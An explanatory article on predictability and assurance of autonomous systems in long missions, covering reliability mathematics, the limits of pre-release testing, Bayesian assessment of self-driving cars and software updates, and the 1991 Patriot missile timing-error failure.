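# Predictability and assurance of autonomous systems in complex, long-endurance operations

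## What predictability means for a machine that runs for a long time

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward a goal for some time without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, planetary rovers, underwater survey vehicles and software agents that carry out computer tasks. These systems may work for minutes or months between human checks. Predictability is how well people can predict what such a system will do, and how often it will fail, in the conditions where it will work. It usually gets worse as mission length increases. Mission length is the time or distance the system operates before people can inspect, repair or reset it. Engineers and regulators respond with assurance, which means both justified confidence that a system is safe enough and the work of building and updating that confidence.

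Definitions of autonomy vary from field to field. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) white paper *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) defines an autonomous aerospace system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control. The definition does not require machine learning. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also separate autonomy from intelligence. They treat autonomy as the degree of latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals, and intelligence as the ability to work out the best course. A chess program that only suggests moves, for example, is intelligent but has almost no autonomy.

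### The working vocabulary

The other basic terms are easiest to explain with one example, an imaginary solar-powered boat that measures water temperature in a coastal bay for six months with nobody aboard.

Its operating domain (or operational design domain, ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as places, weather and traffic, for which its makers designed it and an authority approved it. For the boat, these might be waves below two metres, no ice, and a distance of no more than forty kilometres from harbour.

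Verification checks a system against its specification. If the specification requires the boat to turn away from anything that stands more than half a metre out of the water, engineers can steer it towards buoys and confirm that it turns. Validation checks whether the specification suits the real use. A swimmer's head rises less than that above the water, so the boat could pass every verification test and still fail validation.

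Certification is an authority's formal finding on a given date, usually before release, that a system meets set requirements. For the boat, the maritime agency inspects the vessel and its test records and issues a certificate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The boat's safety case might start with the claim that it will not injure anyone in the bay, followed by smaller claims that support it (the boat detects people in the water, it stops if its cameras fail), each with test results attached. Assurance continues after certification, for instance when the operator reads the boat's log of near misses every week and reopens the safety case because a new marina has brought more small craft.

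The makers of a frozen system fix its learned parts at release and change them only through a deliberate update. An adaptive system uses data to change its own behaviour while in service. The boat's obstacle recogniser is frozen if engineers train it only ashore, and adaptive if the boat retunes it every night on the day's pictures. Adaptive systems are difficult to test before release. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) observes that a system which learns from its surroundings seems to leave testers no stable model to test. A US defence study, the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, had similarly found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts" (quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

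*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) gives two reasons why a frozen system can still be unpredictable. The training data may represent some part of the problem poorly, so the system's output there is hard to predict. Or the learned function may overfit, matching the training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Freezing does keep the system the same as the one that was tested, so the test results continue to describe it.

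### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI, distinguishes two kinds of predictability that people often confuse. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the particular actions it will take once deployed. The boat may have avoided every obstacle in a thousand trials, which makes it technically predictable, but nobody ashore can say which way it will be heading at three in the afternoon on day 112, because that depends on which fishing vessels cross its path.

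Technical predictability falls when field data differ from the development data, or when the system is brittle. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small disturbances to a neural network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour. Spazian and colleagues write that operational predictability falls as the system and its surroundings become more complex, and that it also depends on hidden interactions with other systems and on users' capacity to understand the machine. A longer mission also lowers operational predictability, because the boat meets more situations that call for a choice.

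Neither kind of predictability is the same as reliability. A boat that shuts down whenever fog closes in is unreliable in fog, but its operators can predict exactly what it will do. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) makes the general point that failure can be predictable. A reliable system can also be unpredictable. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, point out that a system without design errors may still produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, and impossible to foresee at deployment. For example, a boat following its rule to wait out storms in the nearest calm water might stop in a ferry lane.

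For most practical purposes, people settle for predicting a rate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable indicators such as performance and safety, at any scale from a single query to a whole field. By that definition, an operator who can predict the boat's yearly collision rate has predicted something useful, even if they can't predict any individual turn. The operator also needs to state the conditions under which the rate holds, since Spazian and colleagues warn that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable.

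### Failure rates and the odds of finishing

The failure rate, which engineers write as λ, is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or task. Suppose it is constant and any failure ends the mission. Divide the mission into short steps of length Δt. The system survives each step with a probability of about 1 − λΔt, and survives all t/Δt of them with probability (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt). As the steps shrink, this product approaches

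R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the probability that the system is still running at time t.

If the boat has a 1% chance of failing each day, it completes 30 days with probability 0.99^30, about 74%, and a year with probability 0.99^365, about 2.55%, or one attempt in 39. (In the formula, λ is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005 per day.) The boat will probably last a month but is very unlikely to last a year, even though its daily chance of failure stays the same. To have a 90% chance of finishing a year, it would need a daily failure chance of about 0.03%, some 35 times lower. Showing by test that the rate is that low takes a great deal of running time.

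A constant rate has an odd consequence: age carries no information. A boat that has survived 30 days has the same 74% chance of surviving the next 30 as it had at launch. Real machines often depart from this, and engineers commonly describe the departure with the Weibull distribution,

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^k)

in which η sets the time scale and k, the shape parameter, sets how the failure rate moves with age. The rate at age t is (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1). It falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 (which gives back the first formula, with λ = 1/η) and rises if k is above 1. Here are three boats with the scale chosen so that each has the same 74% chance of completing its first month:

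| Shape of the failure rate | Fails on day 1 | Completes 30 days | Completes 30 more, having done 30 | Completes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 5.4% | 74% | 88% | 35% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 1.0% | 74% | 74% | 2.55% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 0.18% | 74% | 58% | about 3 in a million |

The number of boats that finish a month-long trial is not enough to distinguish these three cases. The dates of the failures would help, because failures cluster early in the first case and late in the last, but the pattern might not show with only a handful of boats.

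A falling failure rate typically comes from manufacturing defects and software faults that show up early, and a rising one from wear. Hardware often has both, with a flat stretch in between, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve. A fleet's failure rate can also fall because its boats differ in reliability. If half the boats have a daily failure chance of 0.2% and half have 1.8%, the average at launch is 1%, and 76% of the fleet completes a month, close to the earlier figure. But 24% completes a year, nearly ten times the earlier figure, because the less reliable boats tend to fail first and the fleet's failure rate falls, even though no individual boat improves. The same arithmetic applies to one boat whose operator does not know which type it is, so a modest uncertainty about its daily failure rate becomes a very large uncertainty about its chance of completing a year.

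### Why longer missions are harder to predict

An autonomous machine's behavior becomes harder to predict the longer it runs, for four separate reasons that require different remedies.

The simplest effect of running for longer is more exposure to rare events. If a lightning strike or a drifting fishing net has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling the boat on any day, the chance of this happening is 3% over a month and 31% over a year, even though the daily risk stays the same. A month of trials will most likely include no such event, so nobody will have seen how the boat responds to one. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025), which deals with AI programs that pursue goals through many steps, describes testing before deployment as a limited snapshot of the situations that may arise.

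Errors can also build up inside the system. A compass that is off by one degree puts the boat 17 metres off its line after a kilometre and 1.7 kilometres off after a hundred, unless something corrects it. Programs may fail to release memory, and clocks lose fractions of a second. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* singles out recurrent models, a type of learned model whose output depends by design on its internal state as well as the current input. Such a model may respond to the same picture of the same buoy with a different turn on day 90 than on day 1, and a test that starts from a fresh state cannot reveal this. An adaptive system can also learn the wrong lessons from its own mistakes.

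*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* claims that the complexity of a goal does not in itself affect reliability in operation, because developers establish the system's capability before deployment. This seems right for a task that a tester can run from beginning to end, but it holds for a six-month task only if somebody ran the trial for six months.

A system's surroundings can also move outside the tested range. Drift is a change over time in the surroundings or the incoming data that makes earlier test results less representative. The boat's makers tested it in June, but by November the light is low, algae have clouded the camera, and trawlers have replaced the summer yachts. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) holds that the environments of autonomous systems cannot be confined within clear boundaries, evolve over time and may change abruptly. *Known Unknowns*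 (2021), Holland Michel's later study for the disarmament institute UNIDIR, cautions that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The study concerns weapons in war, where an enemy changes the surroundings on purpose, but a bay also changes over six months, though less harshly.

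Finally, nobody is present to repair or reset the machine. If the boat with the constant 1% daily failure chance had an attendant who could restart it within an hour, it would fail between three and four times a year on average and lose about four hours in total. Without the attendant, it has a 2.55% chance of finishing the year, because the first failure ends the mission even though the failure rate is the same. A machine left alone for a long time also goes without the small interventions that never appear in a test report, such as wiping a lens or restarting a computer, which clears many of the errors that would otherwise build up.

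Exposure to rare events is compatible with a constant failure rate, so the survival formula handles it well. Accumulating errors and changing surroundings push the rate upward, toward the bottom row of the Weibull table. A forecast that applies a constant rate from a short trial will therefore tend to overestimate survival, and by more the longer the mission.

### Counting the conditions

A long mission in an empty place can be easier to predict than a short one in a crowded place. A rough measure of an environment's complexity is the number of ways its conditions can combine. If ten conditions matter to the boat (wind, waves, light, visibility, current, traffic and so on) and each can take five values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. Ten more conditions with five values each would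 multiply the count by about 9.8 million.

The count also grows with time if the system's past affects its behaviour. If the boat's behaviour today also depends on what it met yesterday, testers have to consider pairs of days, of which there are about 95 trillion.

Testers do not need to try every combination of conditions, because some cannot occur and many make no difference. If trouble only ever came from two conditions acting together, a few dozen well-chosen tests could include every pair of values, but accidents may need three or four conditions at once. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US research centre, expects exhaustive testing of cars to become infeasible as they gain sensors and control more of their own driving. It sees more hope in efficient searches for the combinations that cause trouble. It also rejects random sampling from the conditions of use, because for autonomous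 systems people probably do not know how often each condition occurs. That objection weakens once a fleet has logged years of service, although the log covers only the conditions the fleet has met.

Where a machine works can matter as much as how it works. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. The signal rarely drops in a suburb, but concrete and steel block it more often in a city, so the same drone is more likely to land on a delivery robot there. They therefore propose that authorities approve combinations of use and context and revise the list as evidence comes in. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018) similarly argues that even when a car and an aircraft are equally automated, the car's open surroundings make it impossible to predict every dangerous situation at design time.

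A narrow operating domain reduces the number of combinations to test. If the boat's approval excludes the two harshest values of each condition, three values remain, and the count falls from 9.8 million to 59,049, which takes 41 days at one test a minute. This works only while the boat stays within those limits. A person or some part of the boat has to detect that the waves have passed two metres, and the boat then needs a safe course of action. With the harbour forty kilometres away and nobody aboard, it may have to get through several hours of weather that nobody tested it in.

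## How much testing before release can prove

A test in which nothing fails sets an upper limit on a machine's failure rate, and the limit falls as the test gets longer. Suppose the failure rate λ is constant and the machine has run for T hours without failing. By the survival formula, the chance of such a clean run is exp(−λT), which is small when λ is high. Engineers can therefore ask how high λ would have to be for the machine to get through the test only 5% of the time:

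exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

After T hours of testing without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T per hour. The 95% refers to the test, which a machine with a higher failure rate would pass less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/T.

For the survey boat's one-year target, a daily failure chance of about 0.03%, the bound requires roughly 10,400 days, or 28 years, of running without failure. Twenty boats could reach that total in 17 months. A thousand could reach it in under eleven days, but none of them would have run long enough for wear, memory leaks or a clouded lens to matter. Testers can run more boats for less time only if the failure rate does not change with age.

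### The aviation target

Civil airliners have a much harder target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that, at this rate, one critical system would have about a 10% chance of causing even one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider this target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/T bound, though, showing that a system meets it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit. The fleet in their example would fly about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so even a perfect service record would provide only about one-thirtieth of the hours needed.

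In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that waiting for a single failure would take 1,141,550 years on average with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units. Stopping at one failure is also unreliable, because such a test would pass a system ten times worse more than half the time. Cutting that risk to about 1% would require waiting for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 units, and budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten units. If the failure rate changes during the mission, testers would also have to test the system in the state it would be in at each point of the mission.

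### Fixing faults and adding backup versions

Developers fix each fault as it appears in testing, and the failure rate falls. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this fall and extends it to predict the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One of the programs failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and the fitted curve reaches that probability after 23 fixes. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve holds so far beyond the data.

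The slowdown occurs because the faults that produce frequent failures show up first, as Littlewood and Strigini describe. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

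Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a trillion, and there are three pairs. At one input a second, this comes to about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a rate too low to test directly. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would if failures were independent. This can happen even if the teams make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. If one version fails on an input, the others are therefore more likely to fail on it too. Separate versions improve reliability,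 but by much less than the calculation suggests.

Measuring how often the versions fail together doesn't help much, because the joint failure rate has to be about as low as the target itself. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as evidence that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

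### What a clean record predicts

An operator may care less about a limit on the failure rate than about the next voyage. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, how likely is it to run for another t? Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test) and updates it with the results. Take an observer who knows almost nothing and treats every rate as equally likely. The clean run gives each rate λ a weight of exp(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of future survival, exp(−λt), over those weights gives

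P(another t hours without failure) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

With t equal to t₀, this is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand. A boat with 30 clean days behind it has even odds for the next 30 and about an 8% chance of getting through the next year. For a 90% chance of a clean year, it needs nine clean years behind it. (The 28 years calculated earlier support a stronger claim, 95% confidence that the chance is at least 90%.)

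Engineers always know something about a machine they have built, which makes this look too pessimistic, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that prior knowledge rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who tests a system for a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it will more likely than not run for a million, essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

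### Cars on public roads

Human drivers set a lower bar than airliners do. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, start from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million failure-free miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Real cars will have some crashes, however, and people will want to know more than whether the rate is below a limit. These are the distances for three different questions, all at 95% confidence:

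| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than for human drivers, if the test has no failures? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower? (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

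A company could plausibly show a low crash rate before release, but only a fleet already in service, such as Waymo's driverless taxis, drives miles on the scale needed to show a low death rate. Fewer crashes may not mean fewer deaths, since a car that avoids most minor collisions might still be bad at spotting pedestrians at night. The death rate for human drivers, which serves as the benchmark, also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

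The figure of 275 million miles comes from raising a single per-mile reliability to the power of the number of miles. This makes sense only if the car stays the same throughout testing and the test roads are a fair sample of the roads customers will use. Neither is likely to hold for 12.5 years, because developers update their software many times in such a period and choose where the test cars go. If they choose dry suburban streets, they learn little about how the car handles icy motorways. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, raise the same objection, but they think a constant failure rate can be an acceptable first approximation if a simple, unchanging safety system catches most of the learned software's mistakes.

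### Targets within reach

Testing alone can show that software meets a modest reliability target. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a utility that offered to show its regulator that a nuclear reactor's shutdown software would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This target was sufficient because the plant had a separate, simpler shutdown system. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, and the test plan called for 5,000.

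Some programs are small enough for engineers to test every input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) describes software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. It has about 134 million possible inputs, and a computer with 32 processor cores, each running 320 tests a second, can test them all within a day. At the same speed, testing the survey boat's 9,765,625 combinations of conditions would take 16 minutes, but testing its 95 trillion pairs of days would take about 295 years. For software that runs continuously, Ashmore measures testing in hours instead of inputs. He calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a million hours with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible.

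### Counting evidence from before the test

Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to reduce the 275 million miles to 69 million, by taking into account what engineers knew before the road test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and an assessor who chooses a curve for convenience to supply them may add beliefs that nobody can justify. With the conservative method, the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can defend, and the analysis assumes the worst case for everything else.

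Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than that of human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits just above the human rate, where the car would be too dangerous but only barely, so clean miles are slowest to rule it out. The odds before the test are 9 to 1 that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore only has to improve the odds by a factor of 19/9, and the number of clean miles is

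n ≈ ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million

where 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ is the gap between the human rate and the rate the engineers aimed for. If the assessors start with only 10% confidence, the test has to improve the odds by a factor of 171, and they need 476 million miles, far more than in the calculation without a prior.

So the saving depends on whether the 90% can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on checks of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, and on the record of similar systems. The saving also depends on the test having no fatal accidents. If the cars have had 43, showing a rate 20% below the 2013 rate for human drivers takes 79 billion miles with the conservative method and about 5 billion with the classical one.

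Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the testing required, even when no test fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the worst case for software that acts only on demand. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure justify a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor specifies only three coarse pieces of that prior and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to 46,861. Both figures assume that demands are independent, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. This is a serious problem for a long mission, where a fault may persist from one day to the next. They also acknowledge that the result still depends heavily on the prior for the strictest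 targets.

Regulators can ask for less confidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains aircraft certification this way. When a new type enters service, the authority needs confidence only in, say, the first six months of flights by a small number of aircraft. Those flights then become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for driverless cars, which ties each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of running without failure in the period ahead.

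Releasing a system in stages limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt before someone notices it, but staging alone doesn't create confidence in the system. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an aircraft type with 1,000 failure-free test flights a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 100 million flights without a failure, however many stages the operator divides them into. The argument for staged release works only if the authority already has good reason to think the software contains no serious fault.

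### Formal proof

A mathematical proof about a program can supply such a reason. It covers every input, and often every moment of a mission. If engineers prove that the boat's software releases all the memory it takes, the result still holds on day 180, which a ten-day trial could not show.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that this kind of evidence supports a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults at all. This measure is especially useful for long missions because it doesn't depend on their length. If there is a 90% chance that a program is free of faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never cause a failure, whether the mission lasts a week or ten years. But one failure traced to the software reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and the assessor must then estimate a failure rate instead.

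Proofs can be wrong, though better tools make this less likely. A deeper difficulty, which Littlewood and Strigini set out in 1993, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. Engineers could prove that the boat turns away from every obstacle it detects, and it might still run over a swimmer whom the camera missed. Nobody has formally defined what a swimmer looks like to a camera in November, so engineers cannot prove that the recogniser will detect one. Even for conventional software, it can be hard to judge how much a proof adds. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, recall the formal analysis of the safety software for Britain's Sizewell reactor. The analysts found some problems, which they judged harmless, and parts of the program were too complex for their tool. Experts then had to judge what the analysis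 was worth. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

### Simulation and chosen scenarios

Simulation makes up for the shortage of hours more directly. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. That exceeds the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock said were needed to measure the death rate to within 20%, but simulated miles are not treated as equal to miles on the road. Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts now centre on the test equipment and the "oracle", the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. Ashmore adds that the simulated inputs must occur about as often as they will in service.

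More running time does not remove these doubts. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that their simulator leaves out something, such as glare off wet asphalt, that would by itself push the crash rate above the target. Then no number of simulated miles can make them more than 99% confident that the system meets the target. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, even a very small doubt about the simulator matters more than the length of the test.

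Accelerated testing works well for metal and rubber because engineers can raise the load or temperature to make a part wear out early. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no comparable stress to increase, since it fails on particular combinations of events. For autonomous systems, testers can instead skip the uneventful hours and stage only the dangerous moments. Suppose the boat meets a swimmer once in 1,000 hours. If it avoids 3,000 staged swimmers in a row, the 3/T bound (counting encounters instead of hours) puts its failure rate below one in 1,000 encounters, which means less than one failure per million hours. At one encounter a minute, the test takes 50 hours instead of three million.

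Staging encounters greatly reduces the testing needed, but the result depends on the estimate of one swimmer per 1,000 hours. If summer crowds raise that to ten, the failure rate could be ten times higher. The staged swimmers also have to resemble real ones, and the bound covers only collisions with swimmers, so any danger that nobody thought to stage remains untested. Most such tests also restart the system for each scenario, which hides any build-up of errors. Kalra and Paddock recommend both simulation and scenario tests, but expect uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars go on sale.

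### What an update does to the old evidence

Strictly, 3/T applies to one version of the software, and T goes back to zero when the software changes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the British nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability has to be demonstrated from scratch. A car company would find this rule hard to follow. If it has 100 test cars and releases new software every month, each version gets about 1.8 million miles of testing. The company can then claim only that the death rate is below 167 per 100 million miles, a limit roughly 150 times the human rate.

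Repeating the same test after developers fix a fault isn't always the cautious choice. Littlewood and Wright argue that it ignores the evidence from the first failure, and a poor program that is retested often enough will eventually pass by luck. They propose a test whose length depends on when the failure occurred. In the reactor example, the original test required 4,602 demands without a failure. If the program fails on the first demand, it must then complete 6,634 more without a failure. If it fails on the last, it needs only 2,033 more, because the long run of successes before the failure still counts as evidence. The rule assumes that the fix did no harm, but there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

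Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old version's evidence counts when assessors are not sure that a new version is at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that its approval required. If the assessors are certain that the new one is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessors had a strong reason to trust the old version's design but can trust the new one only by comparison with the old. A very long clean record for the old version can even increase the miles the new one needs, since the safer the old version looks, the more likely it is that the new one is less safe. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to another city.

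*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to an operating domain where 9% of situations are difficult, down from 14%. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new domain, the assessors are 84.4% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain raises their confidence to about 89.9%. It levels off there because the remaining doubt comes from the assessors' prior beliefs, including how sure they are that the new domain is no harder. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises similar work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who carry over evidence from before a change by assuming that the change was an improvement.

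Assurance of an adaptive system depends almost entirely on that assumption. A boat that retunes its obstacle recogniser every night starts each day with a new version. Under the nuclear rule, its record is never more than a day long, and after one day without a failure, the 3/T bound on its failure rate is still three a day. To claim a lower rate, its makers have to show that the retuning cannot make the boat less safe, for instance by limiting what it may change.

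## An error that grew with running time in the Patriot missile battery, 1991

A software update can introduce a fault that appears only after a system has run for a long time. This happened to the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours, according to the US General Accounting Office's report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). A timing error that grew with every hour had made the radar look for the Scud in the wrong place.

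The Patriot could fire automatically or leave the launch to a crew member. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, part of a US Army history of the war, describes many batteries switching to manual firing. In manual mode, the computer still tracked the targets and prompted the crew.

### The range gate and the clock

When the radar detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where it should appear next and examined only that part of the radar beam, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it; otherwise, it dismissed the detection as a false alarm. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time since the last radar detection, so an error in the time moved the gate. For a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second, an error of a hundredth of a second moves the gate 20 metres.

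The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is 0.0001100110011…, which never ends, and the computer's registers (its short-term storage for arithmetic) held only 24 bits. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the program must have cut the number off after 23 binary places, which leaves 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). This is too small by about one part in a million. The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the calculated time fell behind by

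36,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0034 seconds per hour

GAO published the resulting errors. The last column gives the shift as a share of the range gate, scaled from the 20% that Israeli forces measured after eight hours:

| Hours since start | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
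| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The system could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The distances imply a missile speed of about Mach 6, which matches the Army history, but GAO's own text gives Mach 5. At Mach 5, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too large for the system to track the missile.

### Why the errors did not cancel

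A clock that runs slow by one part in a million should not matter much to a radar. As Skeel points out, tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the program converts both times in the same way, nearly all of the error disappears when it subtracts one from the other. Write ε for the relative error of 2⁻²⁰, and t₁ and t₂ for the true times of the two pulses. Then

t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε)

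For pulses one second apart, the result is off by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

Skeel found that the program no longer converted both times in the same way. Its original code was about 20 years old, and engineers had modified it several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed the routine, but the engineers did not insert it at all of them. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one:

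t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The extra term, εt₁, grows with the system's running time. After 100 hours it is 0.3433 seconds, however close together the pulses are. So improving the arithmetic in only some places made the tracking much worse, and leaving the old conversion everywhere would have been safer. The engineers had been working fast. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, cites the commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel, who said that wartime software changes took two weeks instead of the usual two years.

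### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery was supposed to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally put its batteries in permanent positions and left them switched on.

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They did not calculate how long a battery could run before it stopped working. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours means a 50% shift after 20 hours.

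On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said a software change was on its way. The message did not define a very long run time. Officials told GAO they had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. When the Scud arrived four days later, the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it must have been switched on at about the time the message went out, or earlier.

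The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. Saǧlam adds that the tapes left the United States only on 23 February and did not have the highest delivery priority.

The crew could have cleared the error without the new software by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift at 20% or less and put the battery out of action for under five minutes a day. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, so the crews could also have taken turns restarting.

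American units had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders decided not to use portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Saǧlam traces this fear to a malfunction just after someone plugged one in. The Israelis did use recorders, and GAO notes that they passed the data to the US Army.

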